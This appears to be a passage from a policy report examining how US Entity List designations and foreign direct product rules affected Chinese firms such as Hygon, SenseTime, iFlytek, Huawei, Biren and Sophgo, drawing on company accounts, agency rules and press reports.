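AMD and Hygon set up two joint companies in Chengdu. AMD held 51 percent of Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics, which received the licensed technology and handled production. Hygon held most of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which adapted the design for Chinese customers and sold the finished chips. This arrangement kept the x86 technology in a company that AMD controlled while giving the Chinese side a processor to sell as its own. The first processor went into production in 2018 and closely resembled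 AMD's 2017 server chips.

After the June 2019 listing, AMD needed a license to send more technology or engineering help to either venture or to Hygon itself, and applications faced a presumption of denial. How much they lost is not obvious, because AMD had said a few weeks earlier that its agreement covered a single generation of processors and that it planned no further transfers. Still, the listing ended any chance of a second agreement and cut off support for the first. It also applied the same license requirement to other American suppliers, including those of design software.

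Hygon kept the design it had already received. The license requirement also applied when one listed company in China passed controlled American technology to another, but US officials had little means of enforcing this between two offices in Chengdu. Hygon's engineers developed the licensed design through several more generations, and the fourth was in commercial use by late 2025. The company also sells accelerator chips, which it calls DCUs, for scientific computing and for training and running AI models.

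Hygon's sales have grown quickly since the listing. Stock Analysis' *Hygon Information Technology Co., Ltd. (SHA:688041)* (2026) puts revenue at 2.3 billion yuan in 2021, up 126 percent from the year before, which implies about 1 billion in 2020. Hygon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives revenue of 9.2 billion yuan for 2024 and 14.4 billion for 2025, with a net profit of 2.5 billion. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 4.0 billion yuan, up 68 percent from a year earlier, according to Hygon's *2026年第一季度报告* (2026), and Google Finance shows 5.1 billion for the second quarter. Sugon's sales have grown more slowly, from about 9 billion yuan in 2018 to about 13 billion in 2024.

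American policy probably helped Hygon sell chips even as it made them harder to design. Caixin Global's *Chart of the Day* (2026) attributes growth at Hygon and two other Chinese chip designers partly to US controls on advanced chips and partly to businesses' rapid adoption of AI. Chinese buyers who could no longer count on Nvidia or Intel needed a domestic supplier, and Hygon's processors ran existing x86 software. Its customers include China's tax administration, customs service and several state banks. The country-wide controls contributed more to this demand than Hygon's own listing, which did not restrict its customers' purchases of American chips.

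Revenue is also a poor measure of technical progress, because a company can grow fast in a sheltered market while its products fall further behind the best foreign ones. Hygon acknowledges in its annual report that Chinese chip designers in general still have a technical gap to close, and it spent 4.6 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, almost a third of its revenue. It also relies on outside factories to make its chips, a weakness that the US government later exploited against Huawei. The listing did not put Hygon out of business, but the company's accounts can't show whether its processors would be better today with continued American help.

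### Machines outside the ranking

In its 2019 rule, BIS named NUDT, the Jiangnan institute and Sugon as the leaders of China's effort to build an exascale computer, one that can sustain a quintillion calculations per second. According to outside specialists, two such machines were running by 2021, Sunway OceanLight in Wuxi and NUDT's Tianhe-3 in Tianjin. Researchers who used OceanLight won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, so there is little doubt that the machine existed. Neither machine was submitted to the TOP500 ranking.

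No Sugon exascale machine had appeared alongside them. Sugon's plans relied more on American designs than those of the other two builders, so the 2019 listing would be expected to hurt Sugon most. The missing machine may be the best evidence of a slowdown among the three builders, but Sugon may also have had technical or financial problems unknown outside the company.

China had stopped submitting its leading systems during a period of tighter US controls, according to Tech Wire Asia. The Chinese government has not fully explained why, but there was an obvious incentive for secrecy, because BIS had cited Sugon's public statements as grounds for listing it. A center that published its newest machine's speed, the number of processors and who designed them would be helping American officials decide what to restrict next.

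This secrecy makes the effect of the listings harder to judge. The first exascale machine in the TOP500 was the American computer Frontier, in May 2022, and no Chinese one joined it for four years. The ranking alone would suggest that China fell well behind after the listings, but if OceanLight is counted, China reached exascale about a year before the United States. The delay to Tianhe-2A can be measured because NUDT had announced what it wanted to build, with which chips and roughly when. No comparable plan is public for OceanLight or Tianhe-3, and outsiders do not know how many chips failed in production or how often the finished machines were out of service.

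Other data only partly fill the gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses company announcements, news and other public records because TOP500 submissions are voluntary and too incomplete to show trends reliably. China has about 15 percent of the AI computing power in its dataset, and the United States has 75 percent. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, however, so a few large undisclosed systems could change the Chinese figure considerably.

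### A listed center takes first place

In June 2026 a Chinese machine returned to the top of the TOP500 ranking. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It is housed at the national center in Shenzhen, which BIS listed in 2021. Its builder is the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the same BIS entry includes as an alias. The chief designer, Lu Yutong, earlier oversaw the Tianhe machines. She now directs the national centers in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026), and both are on the Entity List.

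The project began after the Shenzhen center was listed. Site construction started in November 2022, and the center first switched the machine on in December 2025, according to notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) dates the start of hardware development to 2023. The center therefore built the world's highest-ranked supercomputer in about three years, under a presumption of denial for export licenses and, for nearly all of that time, country-wide chip controls.

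*Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, argues that American restrictions drove China to build a fully domestic system. This argument has partial support, since NUDT put its own accelerator into Tianhe-2A when Intel's became unavailable. But China was already developing processors before 2015, so the restrictions at most sped up an existing policy.

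The claim that LineShine is "fully domestic" is harder to check. Its processor, the LX2, uses an instruction set from the British company Arm, and the center has not said who designed the chip or which factory made it. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* attributes the chip to Huawei, which is also on the Entity List. Lockwood found that the machine runs Huawei's mathematical software, which is consistent with that attribution but doesn't prove it.

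LineShine is also less impressive at the arithmetic that AI uses. Linpack requires high numerical precision, but AI models can usually manage with much less, which allows chips designed for AI to run far faster. On a test that allows mixed precision, TOP500 ranks LineShine fourth at 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. El Capitan combines ordinary processors with graphics processors, whereas LineShine has no separate accelerators. Lu's team presents the lack of accelerators as a deliberate architectural choice. Tom's Hardware attributes it largely to American bans on advanced graphics processors, and both may be true.

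Scientists use LineShine for serious research. Dongarra counted 14 Gordon Bell award submissions that had used it, six of which became finalists, in fields from climate prediction to drug discovery. It is only one machine, though, and its owners chose to show it. LineShine kept first place in the next ranking, in November 2026, and TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

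## SenseTime and the face-recognition firms listed in 2019

On October 9, 2019, a few months after listing Sugon, BIS added 28 Chinese police bodies and companies to the Entity List over the surveillance and mass detention of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in China's far-western Xinjiang region. Twenty belonged to the Xinjiang police: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including some of China's best-known AI developers.

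Hikvision and Dahua made surveillance cameras and together employed more than 50,000 people, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu developed face-recognition software, and iFlytek specialized in speech recognition. The other two were Xiamen Meiya Pico, which analyzes forensic data, and Yixin, a smaller technology company. SenseTime was Asia's largest AI software company by revenue when it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong in 2021, according to Fortune (2021). The sale required it to publish detailed accounts.

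### Human rights as a ground for listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had justified its supercomputer listings by nuclear weapons or military ties. Its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) relied only on US foreign policy interests. BIS accused the police of taking part in human rights abuses and the eight companies of enabling them. It made the same brief accusation against each company, without describing what any of them had sold or to whom.

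The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was probably the first time BIS had listed companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve items subject to the EAR. BIS did not have to show that American chips or software had reached police in Xinjiang. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the action would keep American technologies from being used to "repress defenseless minority populations". That aim was narrower than ending the surveillance, and SenseTime could still sell its own software to Chinese police.

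Each entry covered all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial for most of them. BIS promised case-by-case review for a few safety goods, such as explosives detectors and gear that protects against chemical or biological agents. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it extended this to items needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease. None of these exceptions covered chips for training AI models, so the terms for SenseTime were about as strict as Sugon's.

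The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 20 more parties to the Entity List over Xinjiang in 2020. Its June rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), added nine, including the face-recognition companies CloudWalk and Intellifusion, a police forensic institute and a textile maker. Its July rule, also titled *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), added eleven. Nine were manufacturers that BIS accused of using forced labor, and two were units of the genetics company BGI, which BIS linked to genetic analyses used against minorities.

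The listing may have had some effect on SenseTime's business in Xinjiang. KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions* reports that sales to customers there peaked in 2019 at 0.6 percent of revenue (roughly 18 million yuan) and fell to zero in the first half of 2021. SenseTime gave up very little revenue by leaving, and these figures may not include software that reached Xinjiang through other companies.

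### Which SenseTime?

The original entry named only "Sense Time". In June 2020 BIS replaced it with "Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd." and kept "Sense Time" as an alias. The same rule revised Hikvision's entry to name the group's parent company, whereas Beijing SenseTime was only one of several operating subsidiaries. BIS gave no reason for the choice. Such changes require a unanimous vote, so every agency that voted must have accepted the new wording.

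The change mattered in August 2021, when SenseTime filed a prospectus for its share sale. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reports that SenseTime's American lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, had concluded that the restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime. SenseTime told investors that the listing had not had "any material adverse impact" on its business. Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* noted that this blacklisting was much more limited than most people had understood.

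SenseTime also had major subsidiaries in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong, and it described their business in the same words as the Beijing company's, as selling software and related services. On the lawyers' reading, an American supplier could sell a server to Shanghai SenseTime without a license, as long as the server wasn't going on to Beijing SenseTime. Outsiders would have struggled to check that. Axios found it unclear which parts of the business the Beijing company controlled, although that company owned 68 of the group's 100 most important patents. Between July 2021 and the filing in August, SenseTime changed the name in the copyright notice on its main website from Beijing SenseTime to Shanghai SenseTime.

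The narrow entry can't be the only reason the listing had so little effect at first. On May 31, 2020, five days before BIS changed the entry, The Wire China (2020) asked what had happened to SenseTime after the listing and answered, "Not as much as you'd think."

SenseTime warned that it might be unable to "compete effectively in certain business lines" if the listing lasted, according to Fortune (2021). Both this warning and the company's reassurances should be discounted somewhat, since companies selling shares want to reassure buyers but also have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of.

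### The investment ban of December 2021

The US Treasury keeps a separate list of companies it connects to China's "military-industrial complex", and Americans may not trade their public shares. It added SenseTime Group Limited on December 10, 2021, the day the company was due to set the price of its shares.

The Treasury accused another subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, of developing programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". BIS had named a different SenseTime company on the Entity List, so if the accusation was right, the listing did not cover the subsidiary that developed the programs.

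The Treasury named SenseTime Group Limited, which had no public shares because it was a wholly owned subsidiary of the company going public. According to SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021), the lawyers concluded that Americans could still buy the parent's shares. SenseTime excluded Americans from the offering anyway because the American rules might change.

The ban had an immediate effect, unlike the Entity List. Investors withdrew orders that day, according to IFR's *SenseTime is blacklisted on the day its IPO was due to price*, and SenseTime postponed the sale. It tried again within days, this time relying on investors from mainland China and Hong Kong. SenseTime set the price about two weeks late, and the shares rose on their first day of trading, as Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime's Shares Pop on Delayed Hong Kong Debut* reported.

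### Revenue and losses

SenseTime's sales grew for two years after the listing, then fell for two years before recovering.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net result (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.0 | −5.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | −12.2 |
| 2021 | 4.7 | −17.2 |
| 2022 | 3.8 | −6.1 |
| 2023 | 3.4 | −6.5 |
| 2024 | 3.8 | −4.3 |
| First half of 2025 | 2.4 | −1.5 |
| First half of 2026 | 2.9 | +0.6 |

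SenseTime's huge losses up to 2021 are misleading. Early investors held preferred shares, which accounting rules treated as debt until the company went public. As SenseTime became more valuable, this debt grew, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2021* gives a loss of 17.2 billion yuan for that year, but only 1.4 billion after adjustments for this and other items.

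The profit in 2026, by contrast, overstates SenseTime's performance, because it came largely from a rise in the value of the company's stakes in other AI companies. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that, without such gains, the company had an adjusted loss of 386 million yuan, about a third of the loss a year earlier.

### Chips and large models

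SenseTime kept adding computing power after the listing. At the end of 2021 it had 23 computing clusters totaling 1.17 exaflops, and in January 2022 it opened a data center in Shanghai designed for another 3.74. (AI companies usually quote low-precision figures, which are not comparable with Linpack scores.) In April 2023 it said it had about 27,000 graphics processors. Before the country-wide controls of October 2022, its unlisted subsidiaries could normally have bought Nvidia's best chips without a license.

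By August 2026 SenseTime was operating 48 exaflops of computing capacity, roughly ten times what it had in early 2022. The total doesn't show how many of the chips are Chinese. In its results, SenseTime distinguishes "domestic" from "advanced" computing, which suggests that it still considers foreign chips its best. It uses both kinds in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from their scores. SenseTime also plans a center in Hong Kong that would use Chinese chips, and aims to reach 40 exaflops there by 2030.

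Most of this capacity now supports generative AI. In 2023 SenseTime launched SenseNova, a family of large models that now handles text, images and video. Revenue from generative AI grew 73 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 29)* (2025), and made up 80 percent of total revenue a year later. SenseTime reports that one of its 2026 models beat Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4-Flash on tests of office work. The result shows that a company with a listed subsidiary could build competitive models, but it does not put SenseTime at the frontier, because those are the lighter versions of its rivals' models.

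### Why sales fell

SenseTime's revenue fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023. The main cause was almost certainly weak spending by Chinese cities. In 2021, city governments and other buyers of its urban-management software accounted for 2.14 billion yuan, or 46 percent of revenue. In 2022, sales to these buyers fell by nearly half, to about 1.1 billion yuan. This drop was larger than the fall in total revenue that year, so revenue from the rest of the business grew a little.

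Local governments were then paying for pandemic controls and losing income from land sales. They had also been slow to pay their bills. City customers owed SenseTime 2.1 billion yuan at the end of 2020, more than four times as much as two years earlier.

The Entity List is a poor explanation for these lost orders. It did not restrict what Chinese cities could buy from SenseTime, and the company's revenue from its city business rose 56.5 percent in 2021, the second full year after the listing. The city business never returned to its earlier size. In the first half of 2026, SenseTime's entire computer-vision business, including sales to companies, brought in just under 500 million yuan.

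The effect of competition is harder to isolate. Citing figures from the research company IDC, SenseTime says it still ranks first in China's computer-vision market, although rivals may have forced down prices. In large models, it faces many strong Chinese developers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 69.7 percent in 2021 to 41.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Much of that fall probably comes from the cost of running data centers, which its older software business needed far less.

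The investment ban cannot explain the fall in sales either, because SenseTime ended 2021 with 21.5 billion yuan in cash, about 15 times its adjusted loss for the year. The ban may have hurt its share price by keeping American buyers away. The shares traded at about HK$1.50 in August 2026, according to The Bamboo Works (2026), about 60 percent below the lowest price SenseTime had considered in 2021. But shrinking sales and years of losses would have lowered the price even without the ban.

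The listing therefore bears a modest share of the blame. It obliged SenseTime to screen its suppliers and keep American items from its Beijing subsidiary, and it probably made some suppliers unwilling to deal with the group at all. It may also have made computing power more expensive. The accounts don't show these costs separately, so they could be larger than they look, but they did not cause the collapse in city orders.

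### iFlytek, Megvii and Yitu

iFlytek is a better test of a listing's effect on an AI developer, because BIS listed the company under its own name and did not narrow the entry when it revised the Xinjiang listings in July 2020. In October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei launched a computing platform that used Huawei's Ascend chips to train iFlytek's Spark language models. iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, had said that August that Huawei's chip could match Nvidia's A100, an American chip then widely used for AI training.

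Changing supplier would have taken time even if the chips were equally fast, because engineers must rewrite and retune much of the software that spreads training across thousands of processors. It is hard to determine how much time iFlytek lost, because the company was still developing its first large models when it switched.

The listing was one reason for the move. Another was that, from October 2022, country-wide controls barred every Chinese developer from buying the A100 without a license. For the next year, unlisted companies, including SenseTime's unlisted subsidiaries, could still buy the A800 and H800, slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls. iFlytek needed a license to buy them, which BIS would probably have refused. Chinese companies were rushing to answer ChatGPT that year, so the listing probably hurt iFlytek more then than at any other time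 since 2019.

Megvii and Yitu never went public. Megvii applied in Hong Kong shortly before the October 2019 action and let the application lapse. It applied again in Shanghai in 2021 and withdrew in 2024. Yitu applied in Shanghai in 2020 and withdrew the following year. Being on the Entity List may have made it harder for both companies to attract investors, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because CloudWalk and Intellifusion, which BIS added to the list in June 2020 on the same grounds and terms, went public in Shanghai in 2022 and 2023.

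## Huawei and the chip designers: reaching factories outside the United States, 2019 to 2024

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List on May 16, 2019, almost five months before it added iFlytek, which adopted Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023. Huawei was China's largest maker of telephone-network equipment and the world's second-largest smartphone maker. BIS listed it with 68 affiliates outside the United States, citing a federal indictment that accused Huawei of providing prohibited financial services to Iran and obstructing the investigation. It added 46 more affiliates that August. BIS reviewed license applications under a presumption of denial, although a temporary license let suppliers support existing networks and phones until August 2020.

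The listing quickly hurt Huawei where it relied on American software. Google could no longer supply its apps for Huawei's new phones, which made the phones hard to sell outside China. But Huawei's supply of its own processors continued for more than a year.

### Chips the listing missed

Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, designed Kirin processors for phones and Ascend processors for AI but had no factory to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them in Taiwan. TSMC was the largest of the foundries, companies that manufacture chips to their customers' designs. A week after the listing, TSMC said it would keep shipping to HiSilicon for the rest of the year (Patterson, 2019, *TSMC to Keep Supplying Chips to Huawei*).

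TSMC could do this because a Kirin chip was not subject to the EAR. The chip was not American, never entered the United States and, in TSMC's judgment, contained less than the *de minimis* share of controlled American content. The law firm Skadden (2020) lists only one other way a product could fall under the regulations, the foreign direct product rule. At the time, this rule applied only if both the American technology and the finished product were controlled for national security reasons, according to *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Ordinary phone processors were not controlled for those reasons, so the rule did not cover them.

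Some American companies also found sales that the rules still allowed. TechCentral (2019) reported that Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips, and Intel resumed some sales to Huawei within six weeks, after Micron's lawyers had studied the restrictions. Both companies had factories abroad, and some of what they made there probably fell outside the EAR.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department complained, in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, that Huawei was still designing chips with American software and having them made in foreign foundries that used American equipment. BIS therefore changed the foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone. It added a "footnote 1" designation to each Huawei entry, which extended the EAR to two kinds of foreign-made goods: designs that Huawei produced with certain American software or technology, and chips that a foundry made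 from Huawei's designs with certain American equipment.

This first version covered only chips that Huawei had helped design, so Huawei could still buy a finished processor from another designer, such as MediaTek of Taiwan, even if TSMC had made it on the same machines. BIS closed this gap on August 17, 2020. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020) describes this as the purpose of the change. BIS also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, many of them in its cloud-computing business.

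### The two tests

Since August 2020, the rule has applied to a foreign-made product only if the product meets two tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls them the product scope, which concerns how the product was made, and the end-user scope, which concerns who will receive it. The bureau's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* gives the current wording.

A product meets the first test if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which any "major component" is itself a direct product of that technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Equipment built abroad counts if its design relies on the specified American technology. A single inspection machine can therefore bring a factory's output within the first test, and every advanced foundry uses American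 machines.

The second test is met if the seller knows that a company with the footnote is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user. It is also met if the seller knows that the product will go into, or help to make or develop, any part or equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

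The Kirin 9000, the processor in Huawei's main phone of late 2020, met both tests. TSMC made it in a factory that relied on American equipment, and TSMC knew that Huawei had ordered it. The chip was therefore subject to the EAR, and its share of American content no longer mattered. Huawei's entry required a license for everything subject to the EAR, so TSMC needed one to ship the chip.

| Chip made at TSMC with US equipment | After the May 2019 listing | After the May 2020 rule | After the August 2020 rule |
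|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own design, for Huawei | No license needed | License needed | License needed |
| MediaTek's design, sold to Huawei | No license needed | No license needed | License needed |
| MediaTek's design, sold to Xiaomi | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed |

An industry association asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt chips made with older methods, some of which had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused, according to its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Its one concession was a promise of case-by-case review for foreign-made products that could support only 4G or older mobile networks.

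### Huawei's fall and recovery

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei almost at once, according to a Nikkei report cited in Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020). Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple. TSMC had until mid-September to deliver chips already in production. Huawei used its stockpiled chips for a while, then sold phones with 4G-only processors that Qualcomm had obtained a license to supply.

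Huawei's annual reports show the damage.

| Year | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Consumer business (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 | 467 |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 |
| 2022 | 642 | 214 |
| 2023 | 704 | 251 |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 |

Huawei's total revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, and its consumer business, mostly phones, accounted for nearly all of the drop. Some of the drop came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Huawei sold Honor because the brand could not get chips while a listed company owned it, so the listing led to that loss too.

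Xiaomi, an unlisted Chinese competitor, kept buying phone processors made at TSMC. Its revenue rose by a third in 2021, from 246 billion yuan to 328 billion. Comparing Huawei with Xiaomi somewhat exaggerates the effect of the listing, because Xiaomi gained customers whom Huawei could no longer supply, but it does rule out a general slump in Chinese phones. No country-wide control stopped Chinese companies from buying phone processors, so Huawei's listing, once BIS had added the footnote, caused almost all of its loss. Neither Sugon nor SenseTime suffered a comparable loss.

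Huawei went nearly three years without a new high-end phone processor of its own, until it released the Mate 60 Pro with a new Kirin chip in August 2023. The research company TechInsights took the phone apart and found that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, had made the processor with a 7-nanometer process (smaller numbers are labels for newer generations of manufacturing). TSMC had made 7-nanometer chips for Huawei's phones in 2018 and 5-nanometer ones by 2020. Huawei had a supply of processors again, but they were made with a generation of technology that TSMC had provided about five years earlier.

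Huawei's sales recovered despite the rule. Revenue in 2024 was 3 percent below the 2020 record, and it rose to about 880 billion yuan in 2025. Chinese buyers returned to Huawei's phones, and the company's newer businesses, such as car technology, grew quickly. Huawei lost several years of growth and most of its overseas phone sales because of the rule, but it stayed in business.

### Footnote 4 and the AI-chip designers

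On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced country-wide controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment. The same rule created a "footnote 4" designation for organizations connected with supercomputing and AI. BIS applied it to 28 organizations already on the Entity List, including NUDT, Sugon, Phytium, iFlytek and Beijing SenseTime. Footnote 4's two tests are nearly identical to those for Huawei, but they cover slightly more American inputs because they also count encryption software and technology.

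Some foundries had already gone further than the law required before Footnote 4 made such caution a legal duty. TSMC reportedly suspended new orders from Phytium in April 2021, when Phytium's listing carried no footnote and chips made in Taiwan were probably still outside the EAR.

The country-wide controls had their own foreign direct product rule, which covered AI chips above certain performance thresholds. Biren, a Shanghai company founded in 2019, announced its first large AI chip, the BR100, in August 2022 and relied on TSMC to make it. Two months later, TSMC suspended work for Biren while checking whether the company's chips exceeded the thresholds. News reports said Biren was cutting up to a third of its staff and trying to slow its chip down enough to comply. Biren was not yet on the Entity List, so the country-wide rule caused these problems.

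The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Biren in October 2023, together with Moore Threads, a Beijing designer of graphics processors whose founder had run Nvidia's business in China. *Entity List Additions* (2023) contains 13 entries, all with a presumption of denial and footnote 4. BIS said the companies developed advanced computing chips, which could help China build weapons and surveillance systems. It did not accuse Biren or Moore Threads of having a military customer.

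The listing ended Biren's attempt to comply by making a slower chip, since footnote 4 applies regardless of a chip's speed. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains that foundries would need a license before sending either company the chips they made for it. The listing also made compliance simpler for foundries, because TSMC could look up a customer's name far more easily than it could verify the speed of a customer's chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later described the listing as a way to keep foundries from accidentally breaking the performance-based controls.

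Moore Threads announced job cuts within weeks of the listing. Moore Threads and Biren then turned to Chinese manufacturing and kept releasing products. Moore Threads introduced the S4000, a card for training and running AI models, in December 2023, and later released the S5000. Biren sold a smaller chip, the BR106, and then the BR166, which joins two BR106s in one package. Splitting a large processor this way makes it easier to produce in a less advanced factory.

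| Year | Biren revenue (million yuan) | Moore Threads revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5 | 46 |
| 2023 | 62 | 124 |
| 2024 | 337 | 438 |
| 2025 | about 1,000 | about 1,500 (company forecast) |

Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares closed their first day of trading at more than five times the offer price. Biren raised about HK$5.6 billion in Hong Kong the following month.

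Both companies' sales are still small for the chip industry, and both lost well over a billion yuan in 2024. They had hardly any revenue before the controls, so it is hard to judge from their growth how they would have done with access to TSMC's factories and unrestricted competition from Nvidia.

### Sophgo

The second test covers a sale only if the foundry knows, or ought to know, who will get the chips. In October 2024 TechInsights examined a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor that Huawei was supposed to be making in China, and found silicon from TSMC inside. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported that TSMC told the Commerce Department and stopped supplying the customer that had ordered the silicon. Other news reports identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining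 machines. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

The order met the first test, as everything TSMC makes does. It appeared not to meet the second, because Sophgo was not on the list and presented the chip as its own. But TSMC was better placed than most companies to notice a design similar to Huawei's, because it has only about 500 customers, according to The Wire China's *TSMC's Huawei Headache*, and had made Ascend chips for Huawei before 2020. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

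TSMC had supplied one unlisted customer with dies, the pieces of silicon that are later packaged into finished chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in March 2025 that government officials put the number at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next model, the 910C, uses two dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for about a million chips, before losses in packaging. Both figures are higher than the total for 2026 that Bloomberg later reported, when it said Huawei hoped to have as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies available that year, including existing stock.

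The Commerce Department first responded with a letter ordering TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers chips of 7 nanometers or below that could be used for AI, starting on November 11, 2024, according to Nover, in *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*. On January 16, 2025, when Huawei already had the dies, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 16 entities, most of them Sophgo companies, to the Entity List with footnote 4. It cited their work on advanced chips, their sales to Chinese police and a "risk of diversion to Huawei".

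A broader rule for foundries took effect the same day. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained how customers could mislead foundries. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. But a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order a modest chip and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts barred foundries from analyzing the design files.

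Under the new rule, BIS presumes that a chip made with a process of roughly 16 nanometers or below is a controlled AI chip, which needs a license for any destination. A foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer qualifies as "authorized" because it is based in Taiwan or certain other countries, has no Chinese parent and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The foundry or an approved packaging company can also overcome it by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Since April 2026, a designer seeking authorized status has also had to apply for approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the designer applies.

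For advanced chips, BIS had thus largely replaced a list of forbidden customers with a list of trusted ones. Front companies are cheap to set up, and under the old approach BIS had to discover each one before it could list it. The new rule requires an unknown designer to establish its credentials before it can get an unrestricted AI chip. This should make a repeat of the Sophgo case much harder to arrange, although a trusted designer could still lie.

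### Footnote 5 and the Chinese factories

Huawei had become less dependent on Taiwan by sending orders to SMIC, but SMIC depended on foreign machines. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, with the strictest terms for equipment needed to make chips of 10 nanometers or below. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities to the list, mainly Chinese chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, and changed 14 existing entries.

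Sixteen entities received a new footnote 5 designation, of which nine were new to the list and seven were already on it (Holland & Knight, 2024). The sixteen include several SMIC affiliates and the chipmakers SwaySure, PXW and Fujian Jinhua (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). BIS also extended the presumption of denial to most other items for SMIC itself.

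Footnotes 1 and 4 are mainly used to keep foreign-made chips from designers, while footnote 5 is meant to keep foreign-made chip-manufacturing equipment from factories. Footnote 5 covers certain machines produced with American technology, as well as machines containing a chip that could not have been made without such technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. A covered etching machine built in Malaysia with one inside needs a license to go to a footnote 5 company, even if it contains nothing else connected with the United States.

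The rule exempts equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and some 30 other countries, which limits its reach because the most important foreign toolmakers are based there. The US government relied on those countries' governments to impose their own controls.

Exporters had asked BIS to name the Chinese factories that made advanced chips, because since October 2022 they had needed to work this out for themselves. BIS had listed Biren partly to spare foundries a similar problem. In both cases, the Entity List imposed its own restrictions and also helped sellers apply the country-wide controls.

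The December 2024 package also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. This may have affected Huawei more than footnote 5 did, because its Ascend processors are of little use without such memory and the leading suppliers were South Korean and American.

### Ascend chips in 2026

Huawei's current AI processors, the Ascend 950 family, are in heavy demand. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT model in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By his figure, DeepSeek's project alone would have taken most of Huawei's 2025 output, though some outside estimates of that output were several times higher.

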